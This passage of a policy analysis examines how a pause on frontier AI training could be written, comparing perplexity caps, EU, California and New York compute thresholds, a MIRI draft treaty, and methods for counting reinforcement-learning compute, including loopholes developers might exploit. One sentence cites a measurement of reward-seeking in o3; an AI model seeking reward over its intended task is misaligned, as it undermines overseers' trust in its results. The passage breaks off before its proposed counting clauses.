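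Growth rates give a rougher check. The best public score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, though the dates match only loosely because o1 came out five months later. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) reports that OpenAI's rate of improvement doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The usual explanation for Anthropic's change is that coding agents had started to speed up research, but nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later, might explain both changes. If so, RL accounts for about half of each company's current pace. The scores of two companies are too noisy to settle the question, but a regression on a larger set of models gives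 a similar fraction.

### How fast models improve at a fixed perplexity

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), asked how quickly models get better when their base models do not. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and test, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured how well each base model predicted text newer than its training data, with an adjustment for differences between tokenizers. Then he fitted an equation of this form:

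index score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient that matters for a pause is c, the expected difference in score between two models released a year apart whose base models predict text equally well. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight score rose over the same period, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on web text, on code or on a mixture of other material, which somewhat weakens Ord's objection that OpenAI's chart reflects a growing emphasis on code.

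If the same proportion held at the frontier, a perplexity cap would roughly halve the speed of progress, so developers would need about 23 months for gains that now take 12. A six-month cap would allow 3.5 points of progress instead of 6.7. The 3.2-point difference is a delay of about three months at the normal pace, or between one and a half and four months using the ends of Ivanov's interval.

Ivanov says such a cap can "at most halve" the speed. That fits his central estimate, but the lower end of his interval would mean a cut of almost two-thirds. The stronger reason to say "at most" is that his models come from a period when developers divided their effort between pretraining and everything else. Under a cap, compute and researchers would move to post-training and inference, which might then improve faster than 6.9 points a year. Ivanov raises this possibility and isn't sure the trend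 would carry over to closed models.

But the date coefficient could also overstate how much progress would continue if only pretraining were paused. It captures everything other than perplexity that improved between early 2025 and mid-2026, including help from other developers' models. Some open-weight developers fine-tune on reasoning written by stronger models, as Nvidia did with DeepSeek-R1's. When better pretraining improves the stronger models, some of the benefit reaches the open models and appears in the regression as progress at fixed perplexity. A cap on the whole frontier would slow that progress too. Returns from post-training might also diminish as developers used up what a given base model could learn, and 18 months of data on models with many different bases can't show whether that happens.

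Ivanov also held perplexity fixed, which is different from freezing the base model. Under a cap on loss, a company could pretrain new base models as often as it liked, provided they predicted text no better than the limit allowed. A new base model with the same loss and half the active parameters would give the company about twice as many rollouts for the same compute. A pause on pretraining runs would prevent this, so the two rules are less alike than the debate over Pachocki's proposal might suggest. Ivanov's 52% applies to the loss limit. A ban on new base models would probably slow progress more, but nobody knows by how much.

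### Three objections from Anthropic

Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that loss is an excellent research tool and a good predictor of a model's strength after pretraining. But he finds three faults with using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect gains from RL, which he demonstrates with figures on GPT-4o and o3.

The second is that a developer can change the number without changing how capable the model is. Larsen and colleagues and Ivanov both give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be highly capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to words that do occur. Less blatant versions would also work. For example, a developer could train its model to give a probability of 10^-30 to some obscure category of tokens that makes up one in every thousand tokens of the test text. Each such token adds about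 69 to the total of negative logarithms, which raises the average loss by 0.069. A base model with a true loss of 0.83 would then have a measured loss of about 0.90 and satisfy a rule that forbids losses below 0.89, with no damage to anything the developer cares about.

Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would notice egregious tricks, because they could read the pretraining code and datasets and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. They worry more about borderline cases. A company might have good engineering reasons to predict several tokens at once, adopt an unusual tokenizer, or add data that happens to worsen perplexity in ways that extra training cannot easily undo. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. That seems right unless the developer is deliberately worsening its own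 score, which a binding limit would give it a reason to do.

Kaplan's third objection is that companies unable to improve their base models will put more into RL, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in o3, which is one reason to take the warning seriously. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights a related point in Kaplan's reply, that companies could spend the time finding better training methods and hold them back until the limit lifts.

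How much effort would move from pretraining to post-training depends on how long the pause lasts. Epoch AI examined why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and found that OpenAI could not simply put the spare compute into post-training. Scaling up post-training takes extensive testing, especially on large new models, and a lot of high-quality data that takes time to design and collect. In a six-week pause, a company could probably do little beyond the RL it had already planned. In a year-long pause, it could build the tasks and data it lacked, and Kaplan's objection would fully apply.

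Kaplan presents all three objections as arguments against relying on loss alone. He wants companies to combine several measures, including some that account for the effects of RL. A drafter who accepts his third objection could also conclude that the pause should cover RL as well as pretraining.

### Whether an incomplete limit is worth having

Larsen and colleagues accept most of this criticism and still support a perplexity limit. They think a simple version, in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, would be good but less good than other ways of slowing down. They argue that the limit can slow progress even though it leaves out post-training, and that it would do harm only if it displaced better rules. They expect it to make better rules easier to introduce, because companies and governments could add limits on post-training to a real standard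 on pretraining. The standard would need a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki does not name one.

The three also doubt that pretraining would remain the bottleneck. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. That system could then most likely build even smarter AIs despite a perplexity cap. This is their judgement, and they don't estimate how likely it is. They also say it is unclear to what extent further post-training depends on better base models. The November 2026 models make their view somewhat more plausible, because the base models a cap would freeze are far better than the one o3 was built on.

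Even in that scenario, a cap would cause some delay. If post-training alone reached the same point at half the speed, a system that was a year away would be nearly two years away. The extra year would be a substantial benefit to companies that could use it to improve monitoring and security. But the cap would give no warning of the approaching danger, because the base model's loss would stay at the level the rule required while the finished models grew more capable. Anyone who relied on the cap would need a separate test of the finished models from the first day.

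Their argument for starting with an imperfect standard and adding to it later is strongest for a voluntary agreement among a few companies, who can revise the terms every few months. It is weaker for a statute or treaty, where adding RL would require another vote or round of negotiation. By then, the companies would have built their businesses around the training that the first version left unrestricted.

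## How laws and draft treaties count post-training compute

A drafter who wants to cover RL and fine-tuning from the first day can borrow from existing texts. Laws in the European Union, California and New York count post-training towards a model's total compute, and one draft treaty gives it a separate cap. Only the treaty would stop anyone from training, since the laws use compute to decide which companies must notify a regulator, publish safety plans or report accidents. A threshold set for that purpose may be far too high for a ban.

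### The European Union's running total

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. These developers must test their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Because it is hard to predict which models will be the most capable, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest this with evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model lags behind the most advanced ones. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

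The word "cumulative" means that post-training compute counts too. An explanatory passage in the Act applies the word to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples, but not RL. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) clearly cover RL, because they state that developers should include any compute that contributes directly to changes in the weights.

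The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. This closes a gap that the phrase "prior to deployment" could have left, because developers go on training their models after release. The developer should estimate the total compute before pretraining starts, track it afterward, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later gives it two RL runs, one of 1.5 × 10^24 and one of 10^24. The last run brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, so the company has to notify the Commission, even though each RL run is well below the threshold by itself.

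The running total is worth copying into a pause because it stops a company from splitting its training into runs that each fall below the threshold. The idea that a developer's later training never produces a new model makes sense in the AI Act, where the duty to assess risks continues through every update, but it would create a loophole in a pause. If a treaty banned "new models" and used the EU's definition, OpenAI could have trained o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series without breaking the ban, because, according to SemiAnalysis, they all share GPT-4o's base model.

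Outside companies that modify someone else's model face a different test. They take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for a model, if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more FLOP than training a small one. A fixed number would therefore have caught light changes to large models and missed thorough changes to small ones. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed line:

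- one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original model has systemic risk;
- one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission normally begins to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP. A modifier who crosses the line has to document only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier must send its own notification.

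According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the threshold is high enough that most fine-tuning brings no new duties, and the guidelines say that few modifications may currently reach it. The guidelines do not settle who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service. The Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. A pause would need a firmer rule, because otherwise a developer could present its own RL as work for a customer.

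Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to reduce a model's risks or recall the model from the market. Crossing the 10^25 threshold is not itself prohibited. The one-third line is not settled law, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

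### California and New York

The two American state laws set a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and explicitly include RL. California's SB 53, now in force, defines a frontier model as a general model, trained on broad data, that took more than 10^26 operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes in that total the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. This is the clearest wording a drafter could borrow, because renaming a stage of training would not remove its compute from the total.

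Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Like California's law, it set its compute threshold at 10^26, but *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, compares the two laws and lists fine-tuning only under California's threshold. The first version also covered some distilled models, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House* (2026). An amendment replaced the whole article, dropped the clause on distillation and adopted California's definition almost word for word, as the bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's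 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both laws require disclosure. A frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York comes closest to requiring permission, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a company can file it regardless of what its model can do. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California has no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

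Both laws require a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but neither has a firm test for when post-training has changed a model that much. Each large developer sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. That may be acceptable when the worst result is a missing report, but in a pause it would let the companies decide which of their own training runs the ban covered.

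Companies that work with another developer's model may not be covered at all. A frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers. A startup that retrains such a model is a harder case. If it uses 10^25 FLOP on RL for an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 to pretrain, the finished model is well over the threshold. But the startup has used only a tenth of the required compute, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer. The EU's test would not cover it either, because the startup used less than one third of the original compute, which is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

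An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model once the fine-tuning passed a compute threshold set by a new state body, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The bill passed both chambers in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its definition of "post-training modification" is less suitable for a training pause than the compute threshold. The definition included giving a model access to tools or data and building it into other software, none of which changes the model's weights, so a ban on such modifications would stop most product work.

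Both state laws may be short-lived. A draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An executive order also directs federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and DWT considers the California and New York laws possible prime targets. States have nonetheless kept legislating, and Illinois has enacted its own frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

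### A draft treaty that caps post-training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Their draft has three thresholds:

- above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report a training run in advance and obtain approval;
- above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is banned;
- above 10^24 FLOP, all training is banned.

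The approval process for runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ban thresholds is much more demanding than anything in the AI Act or the state laws. The developer must give the treaty's technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts, and either country's inspectors can refuse. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behavior. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't have to be reported.

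The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would rather limit capabilities than compute. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and MIRI argues in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that by then it may be impossible to contain a dangerous one. A developer can estimate compute before a run begins, and inspectors can check the estimate by monitoring the chips. MIRI says it doesn't know how much compute a dangerous model would take and that any threshold is a gamble, so it sets the limits well below the frontier. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars, so one at the post-training cap would cost roughly a hundred thousand.

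The separate cap exists because of models trained before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and had openly released the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those weights or stop people from running them, but it could prevent large modifications, which need many chips for a long time. Under the cap, people could keep using these models and fine-tune them with up to 10^23 FLOP.

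The draft's definition of post-training also includes "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". A company that continued pretraining an old base model on trillions of new tokens would therefore have to stop at 10^23. If the treaty relied on the developer's own name for each stage, the company could call this work pretraining and use the full 10^24.

The draft has two problems that should be fixed before anyone reuses its text. First, its cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to each post-training run separately, with no running total like the EU's. A developer could give a model ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP and use nine times the cap in total. Inspectors would see each of these runs and could refuse the later ones, but a long series of runs just under 10^22 FLOP would not require a report. Second, the draft is unclear about whether the cap covers new models. MIRI's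 notes describe it as meant for models from before the treaty, yet the article bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. If a new model used 7 × 10^23 FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10^23 for RL, it would stay within the overall limit, but the article would ban the RL even though the notes suggest it is allowed.

The technical body could grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. An exception could allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or let smaller runs be approved by default. The United States and China could each veto any exception.

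### What other treaty proposals leave out

Few other proposals set a numerical threshold for post-training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of frontier AI. Four of them focus on verification and set no compute thresholds. The other four are MIRI's draft and three others from 2025, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

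| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Rule for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None |

A high limit on total compute does little to restrain post-training, even if all post-training compute counts toward it. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a developer whose model took 10^26 FLOP to pretrain could still use nine times that much on RL.

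Miotti and colleagues avoid choosing a compute threshold by requiring a licence whenever a modification makes a model more capable. This rule fits what is known about RL better than any of the thresholds on total compute. Ord estimates that the RL that took o1 so far beyond GPT-4o added only about 1% to the training compute, which is too little to matter much under such a threshold. But MIRI's objection applies to a capability trigger, because a developer often cannot tell whether a run will increase capability until it is finished. The trigger could work as a condition for keeping or releasing the new version, with a compute cap on the training run.

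### One model under every rule

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The table shows how much RL would bring a base model with that much training compute to each threshold. It takes each total as given and does not adjust for differences in which operations the regimes count.

| Rule | RL compute needed to reach the line | Compared with pretraining | What follows |
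|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | 0.3% | Advance report and approval |
| MIRI draft, post-training cap | 10^23 FLOP | 3% | Ban |
| EU, outside modifier | 10^24 FLOP | 33% | Modifier takes on a provider's duties |
| EU, original developer | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 times | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California and New York | 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 32 times | Publication and incident reports |

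No developer is likely to spend 32 times a model's pretraining compute on RL, so the American threshold is out of reach in practice. The other limits are far apart, as DeepSeek's R1 shows. By Epoch AI's estimate, R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the MIRI cap. An outside company doing the same RL would have stayed well below the EU's threshold for modifiers. DeepSeek's own total would have been 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's presumption threshold and less than 4% of the American one. All three laws count RL, but the run that produced the best-known open reasoning model of its time would not have crossed any of their thresholds.

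This fault matters less in a reporting law than it would in a ban. If a reporting threshold misses a run, the regulator lacks some information and may be able to ask for it later, whereas a run that a ban misses produces a more capable model. A drafter who copies "one third" into a pause because it comes from an established law would allow a third party to put two thirds more compute into RL than DeepSeek did.

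The EU's fallback figures are a better example to follow, because companies gain nothing by not knowing how much compute went into the model they are modifying. An outsider who could not find out or estimate this base model's compute would have to use a threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 30 times lower than a third of the model's actual compute. For a larger model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10^25 and the fallback is ten times lower.

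MIRI's cap, by contrast, is proportionally strictest for the largest models, which suits a pause aimed at the frontier. At 10^23 FLOP, it is 10% of a 10^24 model's original compute, 3% of this one's and 0.1% of a 10^26 model's. It still leaves room for real training. If generating rollouts and training on them both count, a model with 100 billion active parameters could train on about 12 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each before reaching the cap. Nvidia's RL run for Llama-Nemotron Ultra would have exceeded the cap by 50%, while Microsoft's for Phi-4-reasoning would have been far too small to require a report.

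### Why fixed numbers go out of date

The American threshold already excludes much of the frontier, since Anthropic says most of its 2026 releases stayed under 10^26 operations. The two states do not define models below that threshold as frontier models, and developers do not have to publish reports on them. If California had banned training above its threshold, Anthropic could still have trained most of its 2026 models legally, including post-training.

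Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. MIRI cites an estimate that this compute falls by a factor of about three each year, and it believes the recent trend is much faster. It also expected its treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. At a factor of three, a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit two years later would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 when MIRI chose the limit. MIRI had set it a little below the training compute of near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 in total, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. After two years, the treaty would permit new models better than both. If RL methods improved at the same rate, a run at the post-training cap would then achieve what had taken 9 × 10^23, more than all of R1's RL. MIRI would also restrict research, partly to slow these improvements.

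A threshold therefore needs someone with the power to change it, and the regimes differ widely in how fast that could happen. Among the laws, the EU's is the easiest to update. The Commission can adjust the 10^25 figure without new legislation, and the underlying test compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day, so it changes as they do. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, the first by January 1, 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can check this. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

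Lower thresholds are harder to enforce, however. Koopmanschap and Barten find that inspectors could mostly detect undeclared facilities with the capacity of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, provided nobody was deliberately hiding them. Detection gets much worse below that size. A facility with 100 such chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive cooling equipment outside. At 40% of their theoretical speed, those 100 chips would reach MIRI's post-training cap in about a month. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 chips, would take about six months. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model could therefore exceed the cap without owning enough hardware to be inspected, and lowering the cap would shorten the time needed.

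## Counting the compute of a reinforcement-learning run

A cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is ambiguous unless the rule specifies which operations count. There is little dispute about what to count in pretraining, because nearly all the compute goes into passing a known number of tokens through one model. An RL run uses several models and several kinds of machine, and discards much of its output. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) noted that there was no standard method for measuring a model's training compute. The European Commission's guidelines have since described two methods, but developers still differ in what they include when they report the compute of an RL run.

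### What an RL run consumes

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Many RL systems also run each token through a frozen reference copy of the model, which takes about 2 more, to keep the trained version from drifting too far. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts all three for GRPO, for a total of 10 FLOP per parameter per token. PPO, an older RL algorithm, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict scores. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) counts the critic's compute as well as the time spent copying new weights to the machines that generate rollouts.

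The compute needed for scoring varies most. Comparing a number with a reference answer takes almost none, but a language model that grades essays may need as much hardware as the model in training. *RLPE* (2026) describes a small run on five chips, of which two held and updated the model, one generated rollouts, and two graded them. A count that left out grading would have missed 40% of the hardware.

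Many rollouts never lead to an update. GRPO skips groups in which every rollout earns the same score, which happens when the task is too easy or too hard. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* therefore counts the compute used to generate these rollouts, but no compute for training on them.

Environments also need ordinary processors (CPUs). *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), a report on a model that learns to operate desktop computers, describes CPUs that run the desktops while GPUs generate the model's responses and update its weights. A single episode can last more than 40 minutes. The CPUs perform few operations compared with the GPUs, but the run needs them.

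The compute count for an RL run also depends on whether it includes failed and discarded runs. *Piccolo* (2026) reports 647 training attempts, which together took about 6,300 chip-hours. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports only the stages that led to the released model, including 763 GPU-hours of RL, and explicitly excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. Either figure is legitimate in a technical report. Under a cap, however, counting only the stages behind the released model would let a developer start ten RL runs of 4 × 10^22 FLOP from the same model, keep the best result and declare 4 × 10^22 FLOP after using 4 × 10^23.

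### Counting operations from the architecture

The first standard method multiplies tokens by parameters. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters generates 10^12 tokens during RL, which equals 100 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. This is a realistic amount for a large run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the AI company Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts for its open-weight model Beam. Suppose also that the developer trains on a quarter of the tokens and discards the rest, and that a judge model of the same size processes all the generated tokens.

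| Operation | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 2 × 37 × 10^9 × 10^12 | 7.4 × 10^22 | 7.4 × 10^22 |
| Updating weights on a quarter of the tokens | 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 2.5 × 10^11 | 5.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Judging every token | 2 × 37 × 10^9 × 10^12 | 7.4 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^23 |

Under a cap of 10^23 FLOP, such as the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, this run is lawful if only updates count, since they use 56% of the cap. Counting generation as well puts the run 30% over the cap, and including the judge brings it to twice the cap. A frozen reference copy that reads the quarter of the generated text used for training would add another 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

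Counting only updates would also change how developers train. They could generate as many rollouts as they liked, keep the few most instructive and use the whole allowance to train on those. Some methods would not be counted at all. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which make small random changes to the weights, score each altered model and adjust the weights based on the scores. Evolution strategies use compute only for generation, so a rule that counted only backward passes would record zero FLOP even though the method changes the model.

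The same comparison shows why a cap on the number of rollouts would be a poor substitute for a cap on compute. The evolution runs produced 4.7 times as many rollouts as the GRPO runs, but the GRPO runs used 1.2 to 1.3 times as much compute, because their rollouts were longer and each token took five times as many operations.

Counting only generated tokens can miss much of the compute a model uses. The figures in that comparison leave out the prompts, which hardly matters when the prompt is a short question. But an agent also reads web pages, files and error messages, and its software may send the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. If each of 20 turns adds 3,000 tokens, the final conversation has 60,000. Unless the system stores its earlier calculations, the model processes 630,000 tokens in total, more than ten times as many. A rule should therefore count all the tokens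 a model processes, including those it didn't generate.

### Counting chips and hours

The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

An inspector can check the number of chips and the hours they ran without seeing any code or data. The chip's peak speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet, although it depends on the number format. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu use a peak about 50% higher for training with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the work achieves, is harder to establish, and in RL it is usually low.

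*TIDE* (2026) gives two reasons, both due to the uneven length of rollouts. Chips that finish early sit idle until the slowest rollout ends. The chips still working are also inefficient, because a chip must load all the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and with few rollouts left it spends most of its time loading rather than calculating. *EngGPT2* (2026), which estimates a model's compute for the purposes of the EU's AI Act, also lists frequent synchronisation, pauses for evaluation and small batches.

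The most detailed disclosure by this method comes from Thomson Reuters. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) describes how the company retrained Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight Chinese model with 17 billion active parameters, for legal, tax and news work. It applies the EU's hardware formula to each stage and lists the judge models separately. The last column below recalculates each stage with the utilisation rates from Denain and Wu's study of research spending. They assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and 5% to 20% for RL. Preference training is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to RL, so it gets the higher range here.

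| Stage | Chips | Hours | Utilisation | FLOP as reported | FLOP with Denain and Wu's utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Preference training | 64 | 16 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^21 to 2.8 × 10^21 |
| RL, first stage | 208 | 64 | 35% | 3.8 × 10^22 | 5.4 × 10^21 to 2.2 × 10^22 |
| Judges, first stage | 32 | 64 | 35% | 5.8 × 10^21 | 8.3 × 10^20 to 3.3 × 10^21 |
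| RL, second stage | 224 | 137 | 56% | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^22 to 5.0 × 10^22 |
| Judges, second stage | 32 | 137 | 56% | 2.0 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^21 to 7.1 × 10^21 |
| Total | | | | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^23 |

The total falls by a factor of 2.5 to 7 between the two columns, although the chips and hours are the same. The two RL stages and their judges come to 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP as reported, twice the treaty's cap. With Denain and Wu's range, they come to between 2.0 × 10^22 and 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, below the cap. That range is also unsettled, because the appendix to the same study gives 1% to 10% for RL.

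The reported utilisation looks too high. Chen and colleagues estimated it from training a smaller model and applied it to the large one, with wide margins for RL (35% ± 16.5 points in the first stage and 56% ± 19 in the second). They offer the architecture formula as a cross-check but give no result. Continued pretraining used 200 billion tokens on a model with 17 billion active parameters, so the formula gives 6 × 17 × 10^9 × 200 × 10^9, or about 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the figure in the table. That would mean a utilisation of about 7%, not the reported 85%. The 85% may measure how much of the time the chips were busy rather than how much arithmetic they completed. For comparison, Reflection reports 21% for Beam's pretraining.

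An overestimate does Thomson Reuters no harm, since its total is far below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. A developer near a cap would have an incentive to underestimate, and could choose a low figure from the published range.

Other disclosures also support low utilisation figures for RL. *RSIMed* (2026), a report on medical models, gives 2.75 × 10^20 FLOP and 887 GPU-hours for its larger model. This implies about 4% utilisation, using Chen and colleagues' peak speed for the same type of chip. The GPU-hours exclude the separate server that ran the judge, so the true utilisation may be lower still.

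Whether a developer used more compute for RL than for pretraining also depends on utilisation. Beam's RL run occupied about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or 7 million chip-hours, while pretraining took 6,144 chips for a little under four weeks, or about 4 million. If pretraining ran at the reported 21% utilisation, the RL run used about 0.4 times as much compute as pretraining at 5% utilisation, and 1.6 times as much at 20%.

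Writing a fixed utilisation into the rule would end the argument but reward efficient engineering. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a system whose GPUs sat idle while environments started and tools replied. Having the GPUs work on other rollouts during these waits raised output from 147 to 410 tokens per second without opening more environments. A rule with a fixed percentage would assign both versions the same compute per hour, although the second gives the model 2.8 times as much practice. The architecture method reflects this difference, so it is a better basis for a cap. The hardware method can then be used to check whether the developer has reported all its tokens.

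### Gaps that no formula closes

A developer can follow either formula correctly and still get more capability than one would expect from the total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four ways to do this.

The first gap they identify is fine-tuning that the rule does not count. They want regulators to ignore small amounts and to add fine-tuning compute to the total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or across several. The percentage comes from a scaling law for pretraining. Test loss varies by about 1% between otherwise similar runs, so only a 2% improvement is clearly real, and the law implies that this takes 14.4% more compute. This reasoning doesn't carry over to RL. By Ord's estimate, the RL behind the first reasoning models added only about 1% to training costs, so a 15% exemption would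 have left all of it out.

The second gap is model reuse, since a new "student" model can learn from an existing "teacher" model with perhaps a tenth of the compute it would otherwise need. Pistillo and Villalobos propose either applying the rules to the student whenever the teacher is above the threshold or lowering the student's threshold tenfold.

A developer can also expand a trained model by adding untrained parameters and training it further. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute. A developer that treats the result as a new model may also leave the original training out of the total. Pistillo and Villalobos would count the compute from both rounds of training and halve the threshold, or reduce it to a fifth of its normal level if the regulator wants to allow for the largest savings.

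The last gap in the count is inference. They estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They propose converting the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. They acknowledge that this could be hard to enforce for mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute, so regulators would have to watch hundreds of smaller models. Counting inference also suits a law about dangerous models better than a pause on training, because longer answers don't change a model's weights.

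The rules for a pause should still mention inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds attach no obligations to inference. If the pause rules did the same, a developer could argue that generating rollouts is inference, and that more than half the compute in the worked example (before counting any judging) therefore falls outside the rules.

### A counting rule

The following clauses could close most of these gaps. Under them, the worked example would count as 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP or slightly more.

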